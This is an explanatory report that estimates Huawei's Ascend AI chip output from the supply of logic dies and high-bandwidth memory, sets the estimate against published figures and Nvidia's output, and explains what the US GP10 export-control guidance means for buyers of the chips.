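# Huawei's Ascend chip output and the argument over US export controls

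## Ascend chips, the parts they need and the controls on those parts

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said since 2025 that US export controls are turning Huawei into a formidable competitor. Lennart Heim, who led research on computing power at the think tank RAND in 2025, has replied that Huawei can't make enough chips to justify loosening the controls. The US government has drawn on both arguments, at times cutting off Huawei's supply of parts and at other times allowing Nvidia to sell some of its chips in China again.

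### What an AI chip consists of

In this dispute, people use "chip" for both a die, which is a single piece of processed silicon, and the finished package that goes into a server. Huawei's recent products carry two main dies each, so a count of dies can be twice the count of packages. It is safer to use "chip" only for the package.

The package contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory, which holds the data and feeds it to them. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM). The stacks sit right beside the logic dies on a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short wires carry far more data per second than a circuit board could. Joining these parts is called packaging, and it is itself a difficult manufacturing step.

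Slow memory hurts performance modestly while a language model processes a prompt ("prefill") and much more while it writes the answer piece by piece ("decode"). Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved, whereas in decode the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory again for every piece.

Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. Defects land more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one than a small die. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank study from early 2025 that draws heavily on unnamed industry and government sources, compares chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Apple and Nvidia on roughly the same process. Over 90% of Apple's small phone processors worked, while only about 41.5% of Nvidia's much larger dies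 were free of defects. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure at that stage can waste good dies and memory.

### The Ascend models

Huawei's 910B has one main logic die of about 665 square millimetres. The 910C combines two of these dies in one package. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly tested the 910C and found that, when running models, it had roughly 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. DeepSeek found the Ascend chips unattractive for training models.

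The 950 series followed in 2026. It also has two logic dies, but they are much smaller, at around 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, thinks yield is the likely reason, since the 950 depends far more than the 910C did on dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. The two variants, the 950PR and the 950DT, have the same logic dies but different memory.

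| Chip | Main logic dies | Memory | When it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | One, about 665 mm² | 64 GB of HBM | Most of 2024's shipments |
| 910C | Two, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of HBM | Most of 2025's shipments |
| 950PR | Two, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB, probably not HBM | Mass production from early 2026 |
| 950DT | Two, about 400 mm² each | 144 GB of HBM, or 96 GB in a smaller version | Scheduled for late 2026 |

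The table says the 950PR "probably" uses slower phone-type memory instead of HBM because the evidence is indirect. The chip moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and logic, half the 910C's rate, although both have the same memory capacity. A purported photograph of the chip shows what look like memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. At the start of 2026, Chinese HBM was too scarce to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, while phone-type memory was plentiful. Epoch AI acknowledges that the memory could instead be a custom hybrid. Either way, the design makes sense as a way to ration HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters least, and keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which reaches 4 terabytes a second. That is comparable to the H100, though the 950DT has only about half the H100's arithmetic speed.

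### The controls

The measures that bear on these parts are:

- 2020: the United States tightened its blacklisting of Huawei, which cut the company off from TSMC.
- October 2022: the United States barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted the tools for making advanced chips there. An update in October 2023 caught the slightly altered chips that Nvidia had kept selling.
- Mid-2023: Dutch controls took effect on some of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns.
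- December 2024: the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China. It announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December.
- January 2025: the "Foundry Rule" limited advanced chip production at plants such as TSMC's to approved designers, to stop orders through front companies.
- April 2025: the United States required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet the earlier limits.

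These measures have opposing effects on Ascend, which the public argument often fails to distinguish. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales, like the H20 rule, raise demand for Ascend by leaving Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives. Restrictions on dies, memory and tools reduce the number of Ascend chips Huawei can supply. Huang's complaint is mostly about the sales restrictions. Heim's reply depends on the restrictions on parts and tools, and on how well they have worked.

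### Logic dies

Huawei designs its own logic dies and has relied on others to make them. It planned to have TSMC produce an AI chip, but the 2020 listing interrupted that plan. TSMC later made Ascend dies for an intermediary, which passed them to Huawei in breach of the controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. US officials told CSIS that it was more than 2 million. The two figures are compatible because the officials gave only a minimum, but the difference between them is enough for up to 450,000 910C chips, which use two dies each.

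In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim estimated that the dies gave China about as much computing power as a million H100s, and called the episode a "massive failure" of enforcement. TSMC says it stopped making and selling the dies after October 2024. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the stock within nine months, or by about mid-2026.

After that the dies have to come from SMIC, which has had a 7 nm production line since July 2021. (Labels like "7 nm" name generations of manufacturing process; a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025), also for SemiAnalysis, reported that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of the year that the supply of dies would no longer limit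 Ascend production.

### Manufacturing tools

SMIC has been short of chipmaking equipment, though at first not of lithography machines, which get most of the attention. It had bought those ahead of the Dutch controls, and by late 2024 had enough for 85,000 advanced wafers a month across two plants. But it was making only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, according to CSIS's sources, because it lacked American tools for etching, for depositing thin layers and for inspection. The lack of inspection tools also kept yield down. SMIC then obtained more equipment inside China and aimed for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates 45,000 for the same date and calls that figure conservative.

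The limit on quantity has loosened a good deal, but the limit on how advanced the dies can be has held up better. Making the densest circuits economically requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China. SMIC has to use an older type of machine and expose the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and is more prone to error. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to 5–7 nm-class processes until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin.

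Delays weaken the tool controls. When the US adds a restriction, Japan and the Netherlands often match it six months later or never, as Patel and colleagues point out, and Chinese firms can buy years' worth of equipment in the meantime.

### Memory

Timing weakened the memory rule even more. The press reported the plan by the summer of 2024, months before the rule came out, and Chinese firms bought what they could while sales were still legal. SemiAnalysis counts about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. About 7 million of those arrived in the month between the announcement and the compliance date.

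A 910C needs eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Each chip also needs two dies, and the TSMC dies would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. Both estimates ignore packaging losses and the dies and memory used in 910Bs. Still, the two foreign stockpiles match fairly closely, and Huawei could build most of its 910 generation from them with little help from Chinese factories.

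The memory stock is poorly suited to the next generation of chips. It consists largely of 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older type, while even the smaller version of the 950DT uses four 24-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI therefore assumes that what was left at the start of 2026 goes into more 910Cs and that the whole stock is used up by the end of the year. It also assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and other Chinese designers got the rest.

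Huawei's main prospective source of new HBM is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. Late in 2026 CXMT was only getting started on HBM3E, an advanced type. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that the company planned to go ahead although as little as 20% of its output was usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives more detail from Reuters' two sources, including a yield of 20% to 30%, against around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, and limited production within two months. One source said that CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in testing. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that production was already under way in small quantities. The difference may depend on whether the samples CXMT had sent to Chinese chip designers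 count as production.

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's model, in which CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name from an unnamed source. CXMT may have been delivering older types of HBM in moderate numbers without publicity, or Epoch AI's figure may be too high. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

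There is stronger evidence that memory is now the tightest of the three inputs. Patel and colleagues noted that during the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. That request may have been partly a negotiating tactic, but later price rises are also consistent with a memory constraint. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

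### What the teardowns found

Much of the evidence on the parts' origins comes from taking the chips apart. In 2024 the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card and ground down its processor, apparently a 910B. It found TSMC technology inside, according to Heise's *Surprise*. A year later the firm opened several samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found older HBM and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die matched the one from the 2024 analysis and had not been made more recently, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

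In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. This is strong evidence that Huawei drew heavily on its stock of foreign dies. It is much weaker evidence about the share of dies SMIC made, because nobody has said how the samples were chosen, and a company working through a stockpile would ship the older dies first. The teardowns also covered only the 910 generation, so they cannot show what is inside a 950.

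### How large the illicit supply is

Some controlled goods still reach China illegally, though outsiders can only guess how much. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM could supply about 80,000 950DT chips in 2026, and that smuggling in 2025 let Huawei keep enough HBM in its stockpile for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative". It infers the volume from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Popa reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and if the true price is above $15, the same revenue means less smuggled memory.

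Smuggled Nvidia chips add to China's computing power but not to Huawei's output. Heim wrote in 2025 that estimates typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. CSIS cites press reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. At around $40,000 a chip, roughly the price of a recent top Nvidia model, $800 million would buy 20,000 chips, the same order of magnitude as the estimates Heim described. The TSMC dies were a far bigger breach, enough for more than a million Ascend chips.

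## How to estimate Huawei's output, and why published figures differ

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outsiders rely on leaked plans, officials' statements, and estimates based on the supply of parts. Readers can check only the estimates.

Each chip needs a set number of logic dies and memory stacks. Whichever part runs out first limits output, and packaging then ruins some of the assembled chips:

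finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Each 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so estimating how many Huawei can build means dividing its supply of dies by two and its supply of memory stacks by eight. Dies and memory can be stored, so Huawei's stockpiles let it build more chips in 2025 than that year's supply of parts would have allowed.

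### Dies

With defects scattered at random, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm². It assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 665 mm² dies in the 910C would work, and about 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the 950. A standard 300 mm wafer fits roughly 80 of the 910C's dies or 143 of the 950's, so it would yield about 14 working dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950.

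The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Ascend chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. The lower figure is close to what the formula gives for a 910C die. The higher one would require a defect density of about 0.14, a little over half of Epoch AI's figure. SMIC may have improved that much, or the reported yield may count partly faulty dies as working. AI dies contain many copies of the same circuit, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty copy and still sell the die.

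Die size also helps check other people's numbers. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, before defects. With yields of 18% to 40%, between 290,000 and 640,000 of those dies would work. They almost certainly meant millions per year, since elsewhere they say that SMIC's entire advanced capacity, which is more than twice 20,000 wafers a month, could make tens of millions of dies a year. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, apparently a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, also treats the figure as annual.

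Even at the annual rate, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.7 million to 3.8 million 910Cs. How much capacity SMIC gives to Ascend is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories, according to 3DTested.

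Timing may explain part of that gap. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes six months to process a wafer and that packaging and assembly take two more. On that schedule, a wafer started after April can't become a finished chip in the same year. When production is rising steeply, that delay makes a big difference to the annual total.

### Memory

Epoch AI works out how much of the foreign HBM stockpile was left at the start of 2026 as follows:

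- Huawei received 80% of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. These contain 6.1 million stacks.
- Only 80% of packages worked, so making them used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 work.

The result is sensitive to the two 80% assumptions, which no one outside the supply chain can confirm. The leftover stock would make 150,000 chips if 70% of packages worked and 410,000 if 90% did. Changing Huawei's share of the stacks by ten percentage points has about the same effect.

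Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, which is reasonable given their shipment figures. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which would have used at least 9.8 million memory stacks at Epoch AI's packaging yield. Epoch AI finds more left over mainly because it doesn't count most of 2024's production as using stockpiled memory.

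### The figures for 2025

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that China could make 200,000 AI chips. At a House hearing on 12 June 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether this was the government's formal figure, and whether it covered only Huawei or all Chinese chip designers.

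In *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Zafar reports that Kessler said Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". This figure is an upper limit on capacity, and it covers only Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it without the "at or below", as a forecast that Huawei could make "just 200,000". Kessler also warned against taking much comfort from the number, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

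Press reports based on unnamed sources gave higher numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that Huawei was poised to ship more than 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000. A Bloomberg story, republished by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, describes Huawei's production plans for the 910C and for dies overall. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) collected several of the estimates in December in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

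| Figure for 2025 | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 800,000 | Wall Street Journal, April 2025 | Planned shipments of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| 400,000 | Epoch AI, 2025 | Reported target for 910Bs and 910Cs |
| 200,000 or fewer | Kessler, June 2025 | Ascend production capacity |
| 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Shipments, using TSMC and SMIC dies; 653,000 are 910Cs |
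| About 300,000 | Gulf News, September 2025 | 910Cs only, including 100,000 kept mainly for Huawei's own cloud |
| Up to 1 million dies | Gulf News, September 2025 | Dies for all Ascend chips, including inventory |
| 300,000–400,000 | McGuire, December 2025 | AI chips, from people familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 800,000 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | All Ascend chips made, in retrospect |

Some of these estimates differ less than they appear to. Bloomberg's figures are 300,000 910Cs and a million dies. The 910Cs use 600,000 dies, which leaves up to 400,000 for 910Bs, at one die each. If Huawei used them all, it would have made up to 700,000 chips before packaging losses, not far below SemiAnalysis's 805,000. The two estimates still differ on the mix, since SemiAnalysis counts more than twice as many 910Cs.

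Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 is harder to reconcile with the other figures, and his quoted answer fits two readings. He may have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies. JP Morgan's 600,000 to 650,000 dies would make about 240,000 to 260,000 910Cs after packaging losses of 20%, so his number would be a little low but reasonable. If he meant every Ascend chip that Huawei could finish, including those with TSMC dies, the later estimates are four times his maximum. Patel and colleagues took it the second way and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

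McGuire's account of SemiAnalysis's estimates doesn't match what the firm published. He writes that it expected up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. SemiAnalysis itself estimated 805,000 finished chips in 2025. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 910Cs made with Chinese HBM in 2026. The 1.5 million that McGuire gives as a number of dies appears to be SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many chips SMIC's dies could have supplied. This probably explains why McGuire describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, three months after SemiAnalysis had published 805,000.

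Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for important memory data, so the match between their estimates isn't independent confirmation. Huawei's revenue offers a rough outside check. Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* cites unnamed sources for a 2025 figure of $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, which is hard to believe because it is nearly the price of a recent top Nvidia chip. If it sold 800,000, the average would be about $9,400, which looks low next to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. However, the older 910Bs were presumably cheaper, and chips that Huawei installs in its own cloud may not count as sales. Still, the revenue figure is consistent with a total somewhat below 800,000.

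### The figures for 2026

The range for 2026 is wider, partly because most of the figures date from 2025. One figure, from US officials, appears in a House Select Committee on China (2025) letter. The letter quotes a press report that an estimate of "a few million" for the 910C was a factor in the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

| Figure for 2026 | Source and date | What it counts |
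|---|---|---|
| 250,000–300,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs made with Chinese HBM only |
| 600,000, plus 100,000 of a new chip | Gulf News, September 2025 | Huawei's plan, using up to 1.6 million dies, some from inventory |
| 800,000–850,000 dies | JP Morgan, via 3DTested, 2025 | Chinese-made dies, converted to a standard size of 700 mm² |
| 1 million or 2 million | McGuire, December 2025 | Two scenarios, each half 910Cs and half 950s |
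| "A few million" | US officials, via the House Select Committee on China, December 2025 | Production capacity for the 910C |
| 1.5 million | Epoch AI, September 2026 | All Ascend chips, whatever their memory |

The officials' figure of "a few million" is plausible only as an estimate of how many dies the logic factories could make. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory weren't a limit. But even two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the whole foreign stockpile at its peak, so the officials' figure is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei could finish.

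Bloomberg's 1.6 million is a count of dies. It covers 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a planned successor with four. The Bloomberg plan therefore comes to 700,000 chips, less than half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million, even though the two published figures look similar.

SemiAnalysis expected output to fall in 2026 unless Huawei could smuggle in more HBM. Epoch AI has it nearly doubling. Its 1.5 million consists of:

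- 750,000 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM;
- 430,000 910Cs, of which the old stockpile supplies 280,000 and memory saved by smuggling in 2025 supplies 150,000;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The two estimates for chips using only Chinese HBM are close, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's numbers show the fall that SemiAnalysis predicted, but it is small, from 800,000 chips with HBM of any origin in 2025 to 750,000. The total hides this fall because it includes the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Whether a 950PR should count as a full Ascend chip depends on whether the buyer needs it for prefill or decode.

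Epoch AI's total is the most complete of these estimates, but it is fairly uncertain. The 750,000 950PRs come from a reported Huawei plan, not from a calculation based on parts. Epoch AI cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips as agreeing with its own result, but that figure is also a company plan. The 240,000 figure assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's forecast capacity only at the end of each year and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these timing assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. It may still be too high, given how little HBM Chinese makers seemed to be producing in late 2026.

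Dies could also be scarcer than Epoch AI assumes. Its figure of 1.07 million 950s would require about 2.7 million working dies, allowing for packaging losses. At 50 dies a wafer, that takes about 4,500 wafers a month, under a tenth of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have. But JP Morgan's figure of 800,000 to 850,000 large dies is equivalent in area to only about 1.4 to 1.5 million of the 950's smaller dies, enough for about 700,000 to 740,000 chips. The House Select Committee on China cites a November 2025 report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour, which would make little sense if dies were plentiful.

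Other designers want that capacity too. Cambricon, a Chinese rival, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. A figure for "Chinese AI chips" can therefore be much larger than one for Ascend alone.

### From chips to computing power

Counting chips gives a 950PR the same weight as Nvidia's best product. Epoch AI instead converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of an Nvidia H100. It uses 8-bit arithmetic for most chips and 16-bit for the 910C, which doesn't natively support the 8-bit format. A 910C counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents and the newer 950 as about 0.5.

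Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or nearly four each. By this measure, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. McGuire also got about 4% for 2026 in his scenario of two million chips. Even doubling Epoch AI's estimate would bring Huawei to only about 8% of Nvidia's output, so the disputes over Huawei's volume matter much less here than in the tables above.

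The measure ignores memory, networking and software. Accounting for software would probably make Huawei's position look worse. In DeepSeek's test, the 910C achieved about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 80% on paper. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Networking may help Huawei, which links 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge its planned 8,192-chip systems.

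Comparing chips by how fast they move data, instead of how fast they calculate, also narrows the gap. By that measure, Huawei's 2026 output is roughly 1.15 million H100-equivalents, between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. This is arguably the better comparison for decode.

Epoch AI's forecast beyond 2026 assumes the foreign stockpile is gone. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than its 2026 total from all sources, and about 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times, but its chips would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, for over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

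For 2030, Epoch AI models an optimistic case in which China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher because it depends on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

Huawei has already changed the roadmap behind these forecasts. In September 2026 it said it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the 960DT, the training version, will arrive three quarters early, although Huawei also admitted that it can't meet demand. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, and Feith (2026) gave a similar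 figure of 17 in Senate testimony. Both figures match a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. If the 960 doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei plans, the lead would fall to about ninefold.

The 960PR could affect volume more. Epoch AI saw no sign of further chips without HBM in Huawei's earlier roadmap. If the 960PR turns out to have no HBM, a forecast based on HBM supply will undercount Huawei's chips in 2027 and 2028, as SemiAnalysis's forecast did for 2026.

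## How to tell whether using an Ascend chip risks breaking US rules

Huawei's sales outside China depend partly on how many chips it can spare and whether foreign buyers think they can legally use them. On 13 May 2025 BIS, the agency Kessler heads, warned companies everywhere that using an Ascend chip may break US export rules. The three-page notice, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), lists the 910B, the 910C and the then-unreleased 910D.

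### Why US rules reach a Chinese chip

US export rules can apply to goods that never enter the United States. They cover an advanced chip made abroad if its designer used certain US software or technology, or if the factory used equipment made with such technology. BIS thinks this is likely for every high-performance AI chip designed by a Chinese company, wherever it is made.

If the rules apply, someone probably needed a US licence while the chip was being made. BIS gives three points at which this could have happened:

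- the designer sent the design files to the factory;
- the factory sent the finished chips back to the designer or seller;
- certain companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, took part in the transaction. Huawei is on that list.

If nobody obtained the licence, people who later deal with the chip can also break US rules. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) forbids people to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service a controlled item when they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

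The case that using an Ascend chip risks breaking US rules is strongest for chips with TSMC dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary in breach of the controls. For dies made by SMIC, BIS relies on the likelihood that the designer or the factory used American technology. A chip's history matters as well as its speed. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* points out that the BIS warning doesn't cover the original Ascend 910, because Huawei bought it legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020.

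### "Knowledge" and the presumption

Buyers can't protect themselves by not asking where a chip came from. Lichtenbaum (2025), a trade lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains why in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that a violation has occurred, and BIS told the whole industry that the probability is high when it published its notice.

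BIS had done this once before. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of US controls, so anyone who serviced a listed plane could no longer claim ignorance. Before that, BIS mostly applied GP10 when a company reported its own illegal export and then needed permission to do anything more with the goods.

The law firm Freshfields compares the 2025 guidance to an industry-wide "is informed" letter. BIS normally sends such letters to individual companies to tell them they need a licence, as it did with Nvidia over the H20.

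BIS also presumes that GP10 applies to the listed chips, so a company has to show that its chips were properly licensed. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) advises clients that they can overcome this presumption, but that it will be hard. The guidance isn't a regulation, though, so a company could presumably still argue that US rules never covered its chip or that no violation took place.

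### Four checks

A company that is considering a Chinese AI chip can work through the guidance in this order:

1. **Is the chip powerful enough?** The guidance covers chips that meet the thresholds in entry 3A090 of the US control list. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. By Epoch AI's conversion rates, a 910C scores about 12,600 and a 950 about 7,900. A 910B, with half the 910C's logic, scores roughly 6,300.
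2. **Where is the company behind it?** The guidance applies if the company that developed or produced the chip is located or headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so selling through a foreign subsidiary makes no difference.
3. **Can the supplier show both authorisations?** One is for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory, and the other is for sending the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier. BIS tells companies to confirm both before they do anything that GP10 covers.
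4. **Is the purpose only technical analysis?** BIS says it won't pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what that chip can do, for example by destructive testing. Teardowns like those by TechInsights are the obvious case. A trial server that runs customers' work would be hard to fit under this exception.

The 950 series meets the first two conditions. It isn't on BIS's list, but BIS says the list isn't exhaustive, so a buyer of 950s still needs the authorisations.

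### An example: 910C servers for a Malaysian data centre

Suppose Huawei offers 910C servers to a Malaysian company that rents out computing power. BIS has named the chip, which settles the first two checks. For the third, the Malaysian company has to ask Huawei for proof of the two authorisations. If the dies came from TSMC, valid authorisations almost certainly don't exist. If they came from SMIC, Huawei would have to show that the US government licensed its dealings with SMIC. Such a licence is very unlikely, because the United States has tried hard to stop Huawei getting dies. The fourth check doesn't help either, because renting out computing power isn't technical analysis.

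The company should therefore assume that buying, installing and running the servers could each breach GP10, even though it has no American owners, staff or customers. According to Crowell & Moring, the ordinary licence exceptions for advanced chips don't help, and the company would need a separate GP10 waiver.

A company that uses an Ascend chip can also create risk for its business partners. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that BIS has stressed that GP10 also applies to banks that support a transaction. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have told industry groups that a company breaches GP10 if it exports any part that someone else will build into a server containing one of these chips. They also said they would treat updates to software that supports the chip as servicing it. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since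 a company that supplies another part of the server arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. He would like BIS to put its interpretation in writing.

BIS lists imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges and "other restrictions" as penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. For a foreign data centre, losing access to American goods is probably the more realistic worry, because it may also want Nvidia chips. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security interests even if the company has broken no US law.

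### The change of wording

BIS went further in its press release than in its guidance, saying that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*. BIS later removed the phrase, apparently in the updated release that Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May.

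BIS did not change the guidance itself, which said only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls and addressed the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". So BIS dropped its claim that every use is a violation, but it still claims authority over users in other countries.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce first responded on 15 May by urging the United States to "immediately correct its wrong practices", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. On 21 May, after BIS changed the press release, the ministry threatened legal action. A spokesperson said that anyone who implements or helps implement the US measures may be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law. That law gives the government broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions against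 China.

Companies that operate in both countries therefore risk penalties either way. China can penalise a server supplier that stops supporting Ascend machines and says why, while the United States can penalise one that continues. The safest course is probably to turn down Ascend business on commercial grounds and never mention the guidance. If companies do this, outsiders will have trouble seeing the guidance's effect.

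### Enforcement up to late 2026

As of early December 2026, BIS doesn't appear to have brought a public case over the use of an Ascend chip. It also doesn't appear to have added the 950 series to its list, although it said it would update the list as needed.

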